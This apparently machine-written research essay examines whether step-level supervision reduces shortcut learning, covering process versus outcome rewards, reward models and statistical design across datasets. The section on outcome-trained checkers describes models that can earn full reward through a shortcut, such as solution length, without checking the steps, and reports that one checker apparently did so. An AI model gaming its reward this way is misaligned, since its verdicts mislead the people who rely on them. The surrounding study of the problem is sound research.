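The collapse alone doesn't show that step supervision was at fault. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* found that earlier maze-solving networks also failed in several ways when the test mazes differed in more than size. The direct comparison with solution-only training is stronger evidence against the step labels. But that comparison tests generalisation rather than reliance on a known shortcut, and the maze-solving networks differ greatly from language models.

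### Rewarding steps or answers

Models can also learn from steps through reinforcement learning. The model writes a solution, receives a score and becomes more likely to produce solutions that score well. Outcome supervision gives full marks to a shortcut that reaches the right answer, whereas process supervision should give a correct answer a lower score if the steps before it are bad.

Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) are the studies usually cited for comparing outcome and process supervision, both in mathematics. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reports that Uesato and colleagues found outcome supervision needed fewer labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, while process supervision greatly reduced errors in the steps. *GenPRM* (2025) cites both studies as evidence that scoring steps works better in mathematics.

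Palandye and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K. Their process reward is the share of the model's steps that match calculations in the reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many. They also tried mixtures:

R = λ · R_process + (1 − λ) · R_outcome.

They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test questions. On 45 of them, they also checked whether the reasoning contained contradictions or unsupported jumps, and counted how many steps would have earned a process reward.

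| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning | Steps that earned a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only (λ = 1) | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |
| Half and half | 57.4% | – | – |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | – | – |
| Answer only (λ = 0) | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |

Rewarding only the steps gave the highest accuracy but a smaller share of valid reasoning than rewarding only the answer. This contradicts the abstract, which says that process rewards produced more valid steps. The models trained only on process rewards also wrote the longest solutions, which sometimes repeated steps or included irrelevant material. One possible reason is that the reward checks calculations one at a time and misses contradictions between them.

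The difference in validity is 18 solutions against 10, which could be chance in a sample of 45. Palandye and colleagues ran each condition once, so even the 10-point gap in accuracy might change with a new seed. They also did not test for shortcuts, and whether a solution's reasoning is valid doesn't establish whether the model used one.

### Reward models beyond mathematics

In mathematics, a program can often check a step against a known calculation. Other subjects usually require a reward model, a separate model that learns to score solutions. An outcome reward model scores the whole solution, and a process reward model scores each step. Developers can use these scores to train a model or to choose the best of its several solutions. Choosing among solutions can raise accuracy without changing how the model reasons, so it provides little evidence about shortcuts.

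*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared outcome and process reward models in 14 domains, noting that much of the evidence in favour of process reward models came from mathematics and similar subjects. The two types performed about equally well when they output a score directly. When they wrote out an assessment first, the outcome model gave consistent gains in every domain, and the process model was not competitive.

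The paper attributes its results to errors in the step labels, which came from a language model. The errors were a particular problem in long solutions, including those where the model makes a mistake and later corrects it. If this explanation is right, the results are evidence against inaccurate step labels more than against step labels in general. Poor triples may have similarly limited training on HotpotQA-small.

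*ContextPRM* (2025) also finds that existing process reward models generalise poorly to new domains. It trains the reward model to judge whether a step fits the reasoning around it, rather than whether the step is correct in isolation. This improved accuracy in several subjects outside mathematics. But coherent reasoning can still begin from a fact that the language model picked by matching words, so rewarding coherence wouldn't necessarily discourage shortcuts.

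### When outcome rewards teach a model to check steps

Step labels may not always be necessary. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to check other models' solutions. The checker writes out its reasoning, marks each step as right or wrong, and then judges the whole solution, but its reward depends only on the final judgement.

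The checkers still became much better at finding faulty steps. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's F1 score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 after training on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong. But when it picked the best of eight solutions, the accuracy of the chosen answers barely rose, from 72.8 to 73.3 per cent.

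Fan and colleagues use information theory to explain when outcome rewards should teach step checking. Let D be whether the solution is correct, Y which of its steps are correct, R what the checker has worked out before writing anything, and Z the thoughts it then writes. If P is the checker's error rate, then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is how much information the written thoughts add about the steps. The terms on the right, measured in bits, are how uncertain the verdict is before the checker writes, how much uncertainty the checker's error rate allows, and how uncertain the verdict remains once every step has been marked.

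Suppose half the solutions are correct, the checker has no information before it writes, and the step marks determine the verdict. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the thoughts must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If a shortcut in the solutions, such as their length, predicts the verdict correctly 90 per cent of the time, the first term falls from 1 to 0.47 and the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. The checker may still examine the steps, but it can get the same reward without doing so.

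The last term helps to explain why the gains were smaller on tasks where a model acts as an agent, for instance by searching for information. Such a model can fail because it never took a necessary action, even if every step it did take was reasonable. Fan and colleagues measured how often the checkers found the first error in records of agents' work:

| Checker | Average over four agent benchmarks, before | After training | Change on HotpotQA |
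|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 42.5% | 45.0% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.7% | 49.1% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 41.5% | 46.0% | −3.2 |

The average rose for all three checkers, but on HotpotQA two barely improved and the third got worse.

In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at judging whole solutions as it trained, but its ability to find faulty steps peaked early and then declined. A version first trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, improved at both. Fan and colleagues suspect that the original model had learned a shortcut for predicting the verdict, though they did not identify the pattern it used. They recommend starting from models that already reason well step by step, and stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the written reasoning starts to get shorter.

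## Designing and analysing a fair test

Many weaknesses in existing experiments have known remedies. Ho and colleagues trained each model once, but Ross and colleagues used five or ten seeds. Gui and Ji let only the models trained on steps write out their reasoning during the test, whereas Wang and colleagues had every model answer directly. In a fair test, researchers would write down their claim before training any models, then combine the better choices from these studies.

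### Fixing the claim, the measure and the scope

Ho and colleagues used four altered test sets, two metrics and three combinations of step labels, which gives 24 comparisons with answer-only training on each dataset. On HotpotQA-small, someone who chose among these comparisons afterwards could argue for either conclusion. If step labels had no effect and the 24 comparisons were independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 71 per cent. The real comparisons overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

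Researchers can avoid this by naming one main comparison in advance. For example, they might predict that on 2WikiMultiHopQA, training on supporting facts and triples will reduce the relative drop in EM by at least 1 percentage point when an unrelated sentence opens every paragraph. They should also state the scope of their conclusion, because it determines how many datasets they need.

The threshold of 1 point matters most when the result is close to zero, because a test that is too small can miss a real effect. To conclude that labels make no useful difference, researchers need a 95 per cent interval entirely between −1 and +1. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on earlier work that fixed such limits in advance.

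HotpotQA-small is too small for this. Treating the two models' losses as independent, a rough calculation from the numbers of lost answers gives a margin of error of about ±2.5 percentage points for its 917 test questions, compared with about ±0.9 points for the 12,576 questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA. Neither figure includes variation between training runs.

### Choosing what to train

Researchers call each training method in a comparison an arm, as in a medical trial. Five arms would cover the main alternative explanations:

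| Arm | What the model learns from | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | Questions, text and answers | The baseline for all the others |
| True step labels | The same questions, with their steps | Whether the labels reduce the drop |
| Shuffled step labels | The same questions, with steps that don't belong to them | Whether the content of the labels matters |
| Extra answers | More questions with answers, at the same cost as the step labels | Whether the labels are a good use of the money |
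| Standard debiasing | The same questions, with the shortcut weakened | Whether a simpler method works as well |

The answer-only arm must not receive step labels indirectly, as it did through the paragraph ranker that Ho and colleagues used on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Researchers could instead give the model all ten paragraphs, which are short and should usually fit within BigBird's limit of 4,096 tokens.

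Researchers testing language models also have to make sure that the baseline answers directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 29 open-weight models, which gave long answers about a third of the time even when told not to show any working. So the researchers also forced direct answers by writing the opening words for the model and stopping it after at most 16 more tokens. On competition mathematics, written reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, by 2.7 points compared with simply requesting the answer alone, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing a direct answer.

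Ariel and colleagues studied prompting, but the same problem could hide an effect of training. A model trained only on answers may still write out its reasoning during the test, and may gain some of the benefit researchers want to attribute to step labels. Researchers should test every language model twice, once with a forced direct answer and once with written steps. Comparing the arms within each format separates the effect of training on steps from the effect of writing them during the test.

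**Shuffled labels** can differ from the true labels in position as well as content. Most supporting facts in 2WikiMultiHopQA are first sentences, so marking sentences at random removes this pattern along with the labels' connection to the question. A better control marks sentences in the same positions but in the wrong paragraphs. If the model does as well with these labels as with the true ones, it has not benefited from learning which facts answer the question.

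For free-text rationales, the replacement should come from a question with a different answer, so that its wording doesn't hint at the correct answer. Training on each set of labels should also be compared with training on answers alone. Ross and colleagues found that shuffled rationales can make a model worse than having no rationales, so the gap between true and shuffled rationales can exaggerate the benefit of the true ones.

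The extra-answers arm depends on how long the labels take to collect. Joshi and colleagues timed 178 crowd workers on 200 film reviews. Judging whether a review was positive took 141 seconds on average. Highlighting the important words took 110 seconds when the worker already had the judgement, and doing both took 263. In 24 hours of work, they could therefore produce 615 new judgements, 783 sets of highlights for reviews already judged, or 328 new reviews with both.

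On unfamiliar kinds of review, half an hour of highlighting improved the model about as much as 24 hours of either alternative. The result was less clear on edited reviews, where the model had to get the original and every edited version right. It did so for 71.8 per cent without any extra annotation. After 24 hours of annotation, the figure was 71.6 per cent with extra judgements, 73.4 per cent with highlights and 70.7 per cent with both. The standard deviations across three seeds were between 5 and 12 points, larger than any of these differences.

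Matching annotation costs is not very useful for 2WikiMultiHopQA, because a program produced both the questions and the steps. Researchers using this dataset should equalise the amount of training instead. Ross and colleagues gave their rationale models two copies of every example, one with the rationale and one without, because this worked better in early trials. An answer-only model that sees each example once gets half as many updates per pass through the data, so it should train for longer if its score is still improving.

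For position bias, the debiasing arm could shuffle the sentences within each training paragraph. This is easy, though it can leave a "he" or "she" before the name it refers to. For word matching, the arm could use decoys like those of Jiang and Bansal. The arm is also a check on the altered test set. If even a method that directly weakens the shortcut fails to reduce the drop, the test set may be measuring something else.

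### Separating the explanations within one dataset

A claim about datasets in general needs a varied collection, with different shortcuts, question types and sizes. To find out why results differ, though, researchers can learn more by changing one property of a dataset and keeping the rest. The table shows how they could test the main explanations for the disagreement between 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA-small:

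| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Small training set | Cut 2WikiMultiHopQA from 167,454 training questions to 3,671 | The benefit of step labels shrinks or reverses |
| Too many relation labels | Replace each of the 33 relation names in 2WikiMultiHopQA with one of about 77 wordings, chosen at random | The benefit of triples shrinks, but not that of supporting facts |
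| Strength of position bias | Build training sets with 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent of the evidence in first sentences | The benefit grows with the percentage |
| Question type | Train on equal numbers of comparison and bridge questions, together and separately | The benefit depends on the type even when the bias is equally strong |
| Missing distractors | Put the original distractors back into HotpotQA-small | The effect of step labels changes |

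Cutting the training set is the easiest of these experiments. The sample should keep the original mix of question types, and each repetition should use a new sample shared by all the arms. The test set should stay at its full size, because cutting it to 917 questions as well would widen the margin of error from about ±0.9 to about ±3.4 points, enough to hide most of the original effect.

If step labels still help after the cut, a small training set cannot by itself explain the HotpotQA-small results. The smaller version would still have about 111 questions for each relation label, however, compared with fewer than 1.5 in HotpotQA-small. Researchers therefore need to change both properties separately and together. These invented supervision effects show why:

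| Training questions | 33 relation labels | About 2,500 relation labels |
|---|---|---|
| 167,454 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 3,671 | 3.5 | −2.0 |

Relative to the full dataset, shrinking the training set lowers the effect by 1.0 point and adding relation labels lowers it by 0.5. Making both changes lowers it by 6.5 points, which is 5.0 more than the two separate reductions combined. An experiment that changed only one property at a time would not have shown this interaction.

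Position bias is harder to control because it is tied to question type. Choosing more questions with evidence in first sentences would also bring in more comparison questions, so researchers should set the percentage of questions with first-sentence evidence separately for each type. If too few comparison questions have their evidence elsewhere, researchers can move sentences. They should then rearrange other sentences in the strongly biased versions, so that every version contains about the same amount of rearranged text. The range of bias strengths should include a very strong one, since Ludan and colleagues saw a benefit only when the planted feature and the answer were highly correlated.

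One dataset can also be held back as a final check. Ariel and colleagues did not use HotpotQA until they had finished all their other analyses. On HotpotQA, the choice of baseline again changed which models appeared to gain most from written reasoning, but a correction that had worked well in mathematics failed. If they had used HotpotQA while developing the correction, they would have had no independent check on either result.

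### Repeating the training and tuning every arm

How many seeds a test needs depends on how much the drop varies between runs. Let s be the standard deviation of the drop across runs of the same arm, and δ the smallest supervision effect worth detecting. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent level, each arm needs about

16 · (s/δ)² runs.

If s and δ are both 2 points, the formula gives 16 runs per arm. If s is 1 point and δ is still 2, it gives 4, though a correction for the small number of runs raises this to 6. Nobody has published s for BigBird on these datasets, so researchers would first have to estimate it by training the answer-only arm several times.

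Those runs also allow a null test, which compares two samples of the same model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses one to check its measurements. Researchers could split ten answer-only runs into two groups of five and calculate the supervision effect as if one group had received step labels. The result should be close to zero. If random splits often produce effects of 3 points, a 3-point effect with real labels is weak evidence that the labels caused it.

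Every arm should also get the same amount of tuning. Ross and colleagues tried three learning rates for one seed in each setting, including the answer-only ones, and used the best rate for the remaining seeds. A model trained with step labels has an extra hyperparameter, the weight λ on the steps. If researchers try ten combinations of λ and learning rate for that model, they should also try ten combinations for the answer-only model, for example of learning rate and training length.

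Researchers should choose the settings by the score on ordinary validation questions. Choosing them on questions where the shortcut fails would give the model information about the shortcut, and an arm with more settings to adjust could benefit more from it.

### Choosing the tests

The main test should disable the targeted shortcut and include a control for the alteration itself. For position bias, the control can be the same unrelated sentence at the end of each paragraph, where it leaves the original sentences in place. Researchers can then calculate

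position drop = drop with the sentence at the start − drop with the same sentence at the end.

Both versions contain the same odd text, so a model gains no advantage on this measure merely by being less affected by irrelevant sentences. Where that text is placed can matter a great deal, as it did for Chen and colleagues on SQuAD.

A second test should target a shortcut that the training was not meant to affect. If a model trained with step labels shows less position bias but is more easily misled by decoys that exploit word matching, the training may have replaced one shortcut with another. HotpotQA suits this test better than 2WikiMultiHopQA, where word overlap is rare.

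The tests should also include changed questions, such as "Who was born later?" To familiarise all the models with the new form, researchers can add a few hundred such questions to every arm's training data. This matters most when the step labels are themselves sub-questions. In that case, the answer-only arm should receive the same number of single-step questions about unrelated passages, so that the arms differ only in whether these questions are connected to the main questions.

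Researchers can test whether a language model's answer depends on its written steps by editing those steps, as Somov and colleagues did. With a model like Ho and colleagues', researchers can check only whether the answers agree with the triples, which is weaker evidence of dependence.

Whatever the results, researchers should publish them for every dataset, arm and seed, including the original and altered scores as well as the drops. They should also report scores separately for each question type, so that others can check whether the mix of questions produced the result. Datasets on which the model failed to learn the steps should stay in the report, because excluding them afterwards would limit the conclusion about step labels to cases where the model learned the steps.

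### Questions, training runs and datasets

The result of such a test can vary with the questions sampled from a dataset, the training seed, and the choice of dataset, because the effect of step labels may differ between datasets. An analysis that accounts for only some of these sources of variation will understate the uncertainty.

Repeated tests on the same questions are a common source of error. Ho and colleagues tested each model on five versions of every altered set, which gives 4,585 answers for each kind of alteration on HotpotQA-small. These are not 4,585 independent results, because a question that is hard in one version is usually hard in the others. *GYROval* (2026), which tests the cultural values of language models, cites a standard formula for the loss of information:

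design effect = 1 + ρ · (n − 1),

where n is the number of answers per question and ρ measures how similar they are. With five answers and a ρ of 0.8 (an invented value), the design effect is 4.2, so the 4,585 answers contain about as much information as 1,092 independent ones.

The usual remedy is to average the results for each question before calculating the standard error (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). When models have answered the same questions, Miller also recommends comparing them question by question, because this removes variation in how hard the questions are. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a Python library for these calculations, notes that standard errors can more than triple once they allow for repeated answers to the same question.

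*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) combines these methods in a single statistical model. It treats the questions as a random sample but the language models as fixed, which suits choosing between two finished models. A claim about a training method is broader, because the trained models are also a sample of those the method could have produced. One way to include both sources of variation is to draw questions and training runs at random, with replacement, recalculate the supervision effect, and repeat thousands of times. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval for the effect on that dataset.

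An interval calculated this way still covers only one dataset. Herbert Clark described the equivalent problem in language research in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers tested many people on a few words, treated only the people as a sample, and drew conclusions about language in general. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, standard tests could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

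Other fields have the same problem. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that few brain researchers would compare five people in one condition with five in another, yet many use as few images or words. *The generalizability crisis* proposes treating anything that researchers want to generalise over as a random sample in the analysis, which includes the datasets if the claim is about datasets in general.

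Pooling test questions across datasets can be misleading. Ho and colleagues used two test sets with 13,493 questions in total, 93 per cent of them from 2WikiMultiHopQA. With an unrelated sentence added, the pooled supervision effect is 4.2 percentage points, with a margin of roughly ±0.9. The two datasets disagree, so this figure is weaker evidence that step labels help in general than its narrow margin suggests.

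### The random-effects model

A random-effects model keeps the datasets separate. Let yᵢ be the supervision effect measured on dataset i. Then

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ, with uᵢ ~ N(0, τ²) and eᵢ ~ N(0, σᵢ²).

Here μ is the average effect across all datasets of the kind under study. The term uᵢ is the difference between the true effect on dataset i and that average, and τ is the standard deviation of these differences. The term eᵢ is measurement error from the limited number of questions and training runs. More seeds and questions reduce σᵢ, but they can't reduce τ, because the true effects differ across datasets however precisely researchers measure them.

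Researchers who fit the model to individual answers must also let the effect of step labels vary between datasets. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a psychological study of reasoning, explains the distinction between random intercepts and random slopes. Here, random intercepts allow some datasets to be harder than others, while random slopes allow the labels to help more on some datasets than on others. A model with only random intercepts assumes that the labels have the same effect on every dataset.

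The simplest version of the analysis uses one effect per dataset. For k datasets with average effect ȳ and standard deviation s, two intervals answer different questions:

95% confidence interval for the mean = ȳ ± t · s/√k

95% prediction interval for a new dataset = ȳ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k)

The value of t depends on the degrees of freedom, k − 1. The confidence interval gives a range for μ. The prediction interval gives a range for the effect researchers would measure on one more dataset, so it also includes the variation between datasets. With more datasets, the confidence interval keeps shrinking, but the prediction interval levels off at about two standard deviations either side of the mean.

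Both formulas assume that the datasets are independent draws from one population and that their effects are normally distributed and estimated with about equal precision. When precision differs greatly, the full model gives more weight to the more precise results. The simple version includes measurement error in s, so its prediction interval applies to a new experiment of similar size.

### Two worked examples

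With one unrelated sentence added, the supervision effect of full supervision was +4.54 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and −2.04 on HotpotQA-small. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 4.65, so the standard error is 4.65/√2 = 3.29. Two datasets leave one degree of freedom, for which t is 12.71. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore

1.25 ± 12.71 × 3.29 = 1.25 ± 41.8,

or about −41 to 43. An effect of 43 points is impossible in practice, since the answer-only model lost only 13.4 per cent even on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The interval is so wide because two results give almost no information about how much effects vary between datasets. Using the familiar value of 1.96 in place of 12.71 would give a respectable-looking margin of ±6.4, but only by assuming that the researchers already knew the variation.

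More datasets help considerably. Suppose that five datasets gave effects of 5, 3, 1, −1 and −2. These numbers are invented. Their mean is 1.2, almost the same as before, and their standard deviation is 2.86. With four degrees of freedom, t is 2.78:

confidence interval: 1.2 ± 2.78 × 2.86/√5 = 1.2 ± 3.6, or −2.4 to 4.8

prediction interval: 1.2 ± 2.78 × 2.86 × √1.2 = 1.2 ± 8.7, or −7.5 to 9.9

The average effect could still be positive or negative, and the effect on a sixth dataset is very uncertain. If 25 datasets had the same mean and standard deviation, the confidence interval would run from just above zero to 2.4, so researchers could say that step labels help on average. But the prediction interval would still run from −4.8 to 7.2, and if the effects were normally distributed, the labels would help on only about two datasets in three. Someone deciding whether to pay for step labels on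 a new dataset would need to know how much the effect varies between datasets as well as the average.

A measured property of the datasets may explain some of the variation. Suppose that the five datasets had 80, 50, 60, 40 and 30 per cent of their evidence in first sentences, in the same order as the effects above. Adding this percentage, xᵢ, to the model gives

yᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ.

For these numbers, the effect rises by 1.3 points (±1.2) for every 10 percentage points of position bias. Accounting for this trend reduces the remaining standard deviation from 2.9 to 1.5. This would only just support the claim that step labels help more when position bias is strong. The datasets could also differ in some other way that correlates with position bias, so researchers also need to vary the bias within one dataset.

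### Counting successes

Papers often report instead that a method gave a significant improvement on, say, three of five datasets. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) shows that such counts are unreliable. If a method has no effect, each test still has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one is 23 per cent with five independent datasets and 99.4 per cent with 100.

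Their alternative tests whether a method works on at least u of the N datasets. One version remains valid even if the datasets are related, as many multi-hop datasets are because they draw on Wikipedia. Researchers first calculate a p-value for each dataset, the probability of a result at least as favourable if the labels did not help. They put these in order and calculate

p(at least u of N) = (N − u + 1) × the u-th smallest p-value.

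Suppose the p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60. The formula gives 5 × 0.004 = 0.020 for at least one dataset, 4 × 0.011 = 0.044 for at least two, and 3 × 0.03 = 0.09 for at least three. Three of the original p-values are below 0.05, but the formula supports a claim about at least two datasets, not three. When u equals N, the formula gives the largest p-value, so a claim about all five datasets needs a significant result on every one.

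This method suits claims about the tested datasets. Estimating the average effect or predicting the effect on a new dataset requires the random-effects model. The p-values must also account for variation between training runs, because otherwise one lucky run on a large test set could count as a success.

### Two objections

Datasets are not a random sample, although the random-effects model assumes they are. Researchers choose datasets that have step labels and that others have already used. Many multi-hop datasets come from Wikipedia, and some share authors and methods. The effects measured on them may therefore vary less than they would across all possible datasets, which would make the intervals too narrow.

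This is a good reason to limit the conclusion, but it doesn't justify leaving out the variation between datasets. An analysis that treats the datasets as fixed supports conclusions about those datasets only. To generalise further, researchers can first define a population, such as all public English multi-hop datasets with step labels and at least 1,000 test questions, and then test all of them or a random sample. They can also repeat the analysis without the Wikipedia datasets. If the average changes greatly, the conclusion should not extend to other kinds of text.

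Having few datasets remains a problem even if the sample is good. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for one common method of calculating standard errors from grouped data. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5 per cent false positive rate actually have a rate of 8 to 12 per cent. Few researchers could find 50 suitable multi-hop datasets. The t values in the worked examples allow for the small number of datasets if the effects follow a normal distribution, but five datasets are too few to check whether they do.

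A more practical objection is that the test requires a lot of computing. Five arms, five datasets and five seeds require 125 training runs, before any tuning or experiments on causes. Ross and colleagues describe the computing required for their 700 models as a main limitation for anyone who wants to repeat their work.

A narrower question needs much less training. To test whether position bias determines the effect of step labels, researchers could use samples of 3,671 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA. Three arms (answer-only, true labels and shuffled labels), two levels of position bias and five seeds make 30 runs. One pass per run would total about 110,000 training questions, fewer than one pass through the full dataset. Small training sets often need more passes, but the experiment would still be modest.

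For a claim about the average, it is usually better to spend the money on more datasets than on more seeds. If each dataset has m pairs of runs, one with step labels and one without, the standard error of the average is

√((τ² + σ²/m)/k),

where σ is now the standard deviation of the effect between pairs of runs, and the formula ignores error from the limited number of questions. Suppose τ is 2.5 points and σ is 2. Five datasets with five pairs each give a standard error of 1.19, while twelve datasets with two pairs each give 0.83 for one pair fewer. For a claim about a single dataset, all the runs should go to that dataset.

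Researchers can also stop early on any dataset where the answer-only arm performs almost as well when the shortcut fails as when it works, since the remaining arms would add little.

### Which results would support which claim

The table assumes that researchers chose 1 point as the smallest useful effect before running the experiment. The last column applies each rule to the five invented effects.

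| Claim | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it | Verdict on 5, 3, 1, −1 and −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels help on every dataset tested | A significant benefit on each one | One dataset whose own interval lies entirely below 1 | Contradicted if the result of −2 is precise enough |
| Step labels help on every dataset of this kind | No experiment can prove this, but a prediction interval entirely above zero would support it | One clear exception, repeated with new seeds | Not supported, because the prediction interval runs from −7.5 to 9.9 |
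| Step labels help on average | A confidence interval for the mean entirely above zero, or above 1 for a useful benefit | A confidence interval entirely below 1 | Undecided, because the interval runs from −2.4 to 4.8 |
| Step labels help where position bias is strong | A clear benefit on strongly biased datasets, which also grows when researchers increase the bias within one dataset | No useful benefit despite a strong bias that the answer-only model clearly relies on | Weak support from the comparison across datasets, with the experiment within one dataset still to do |
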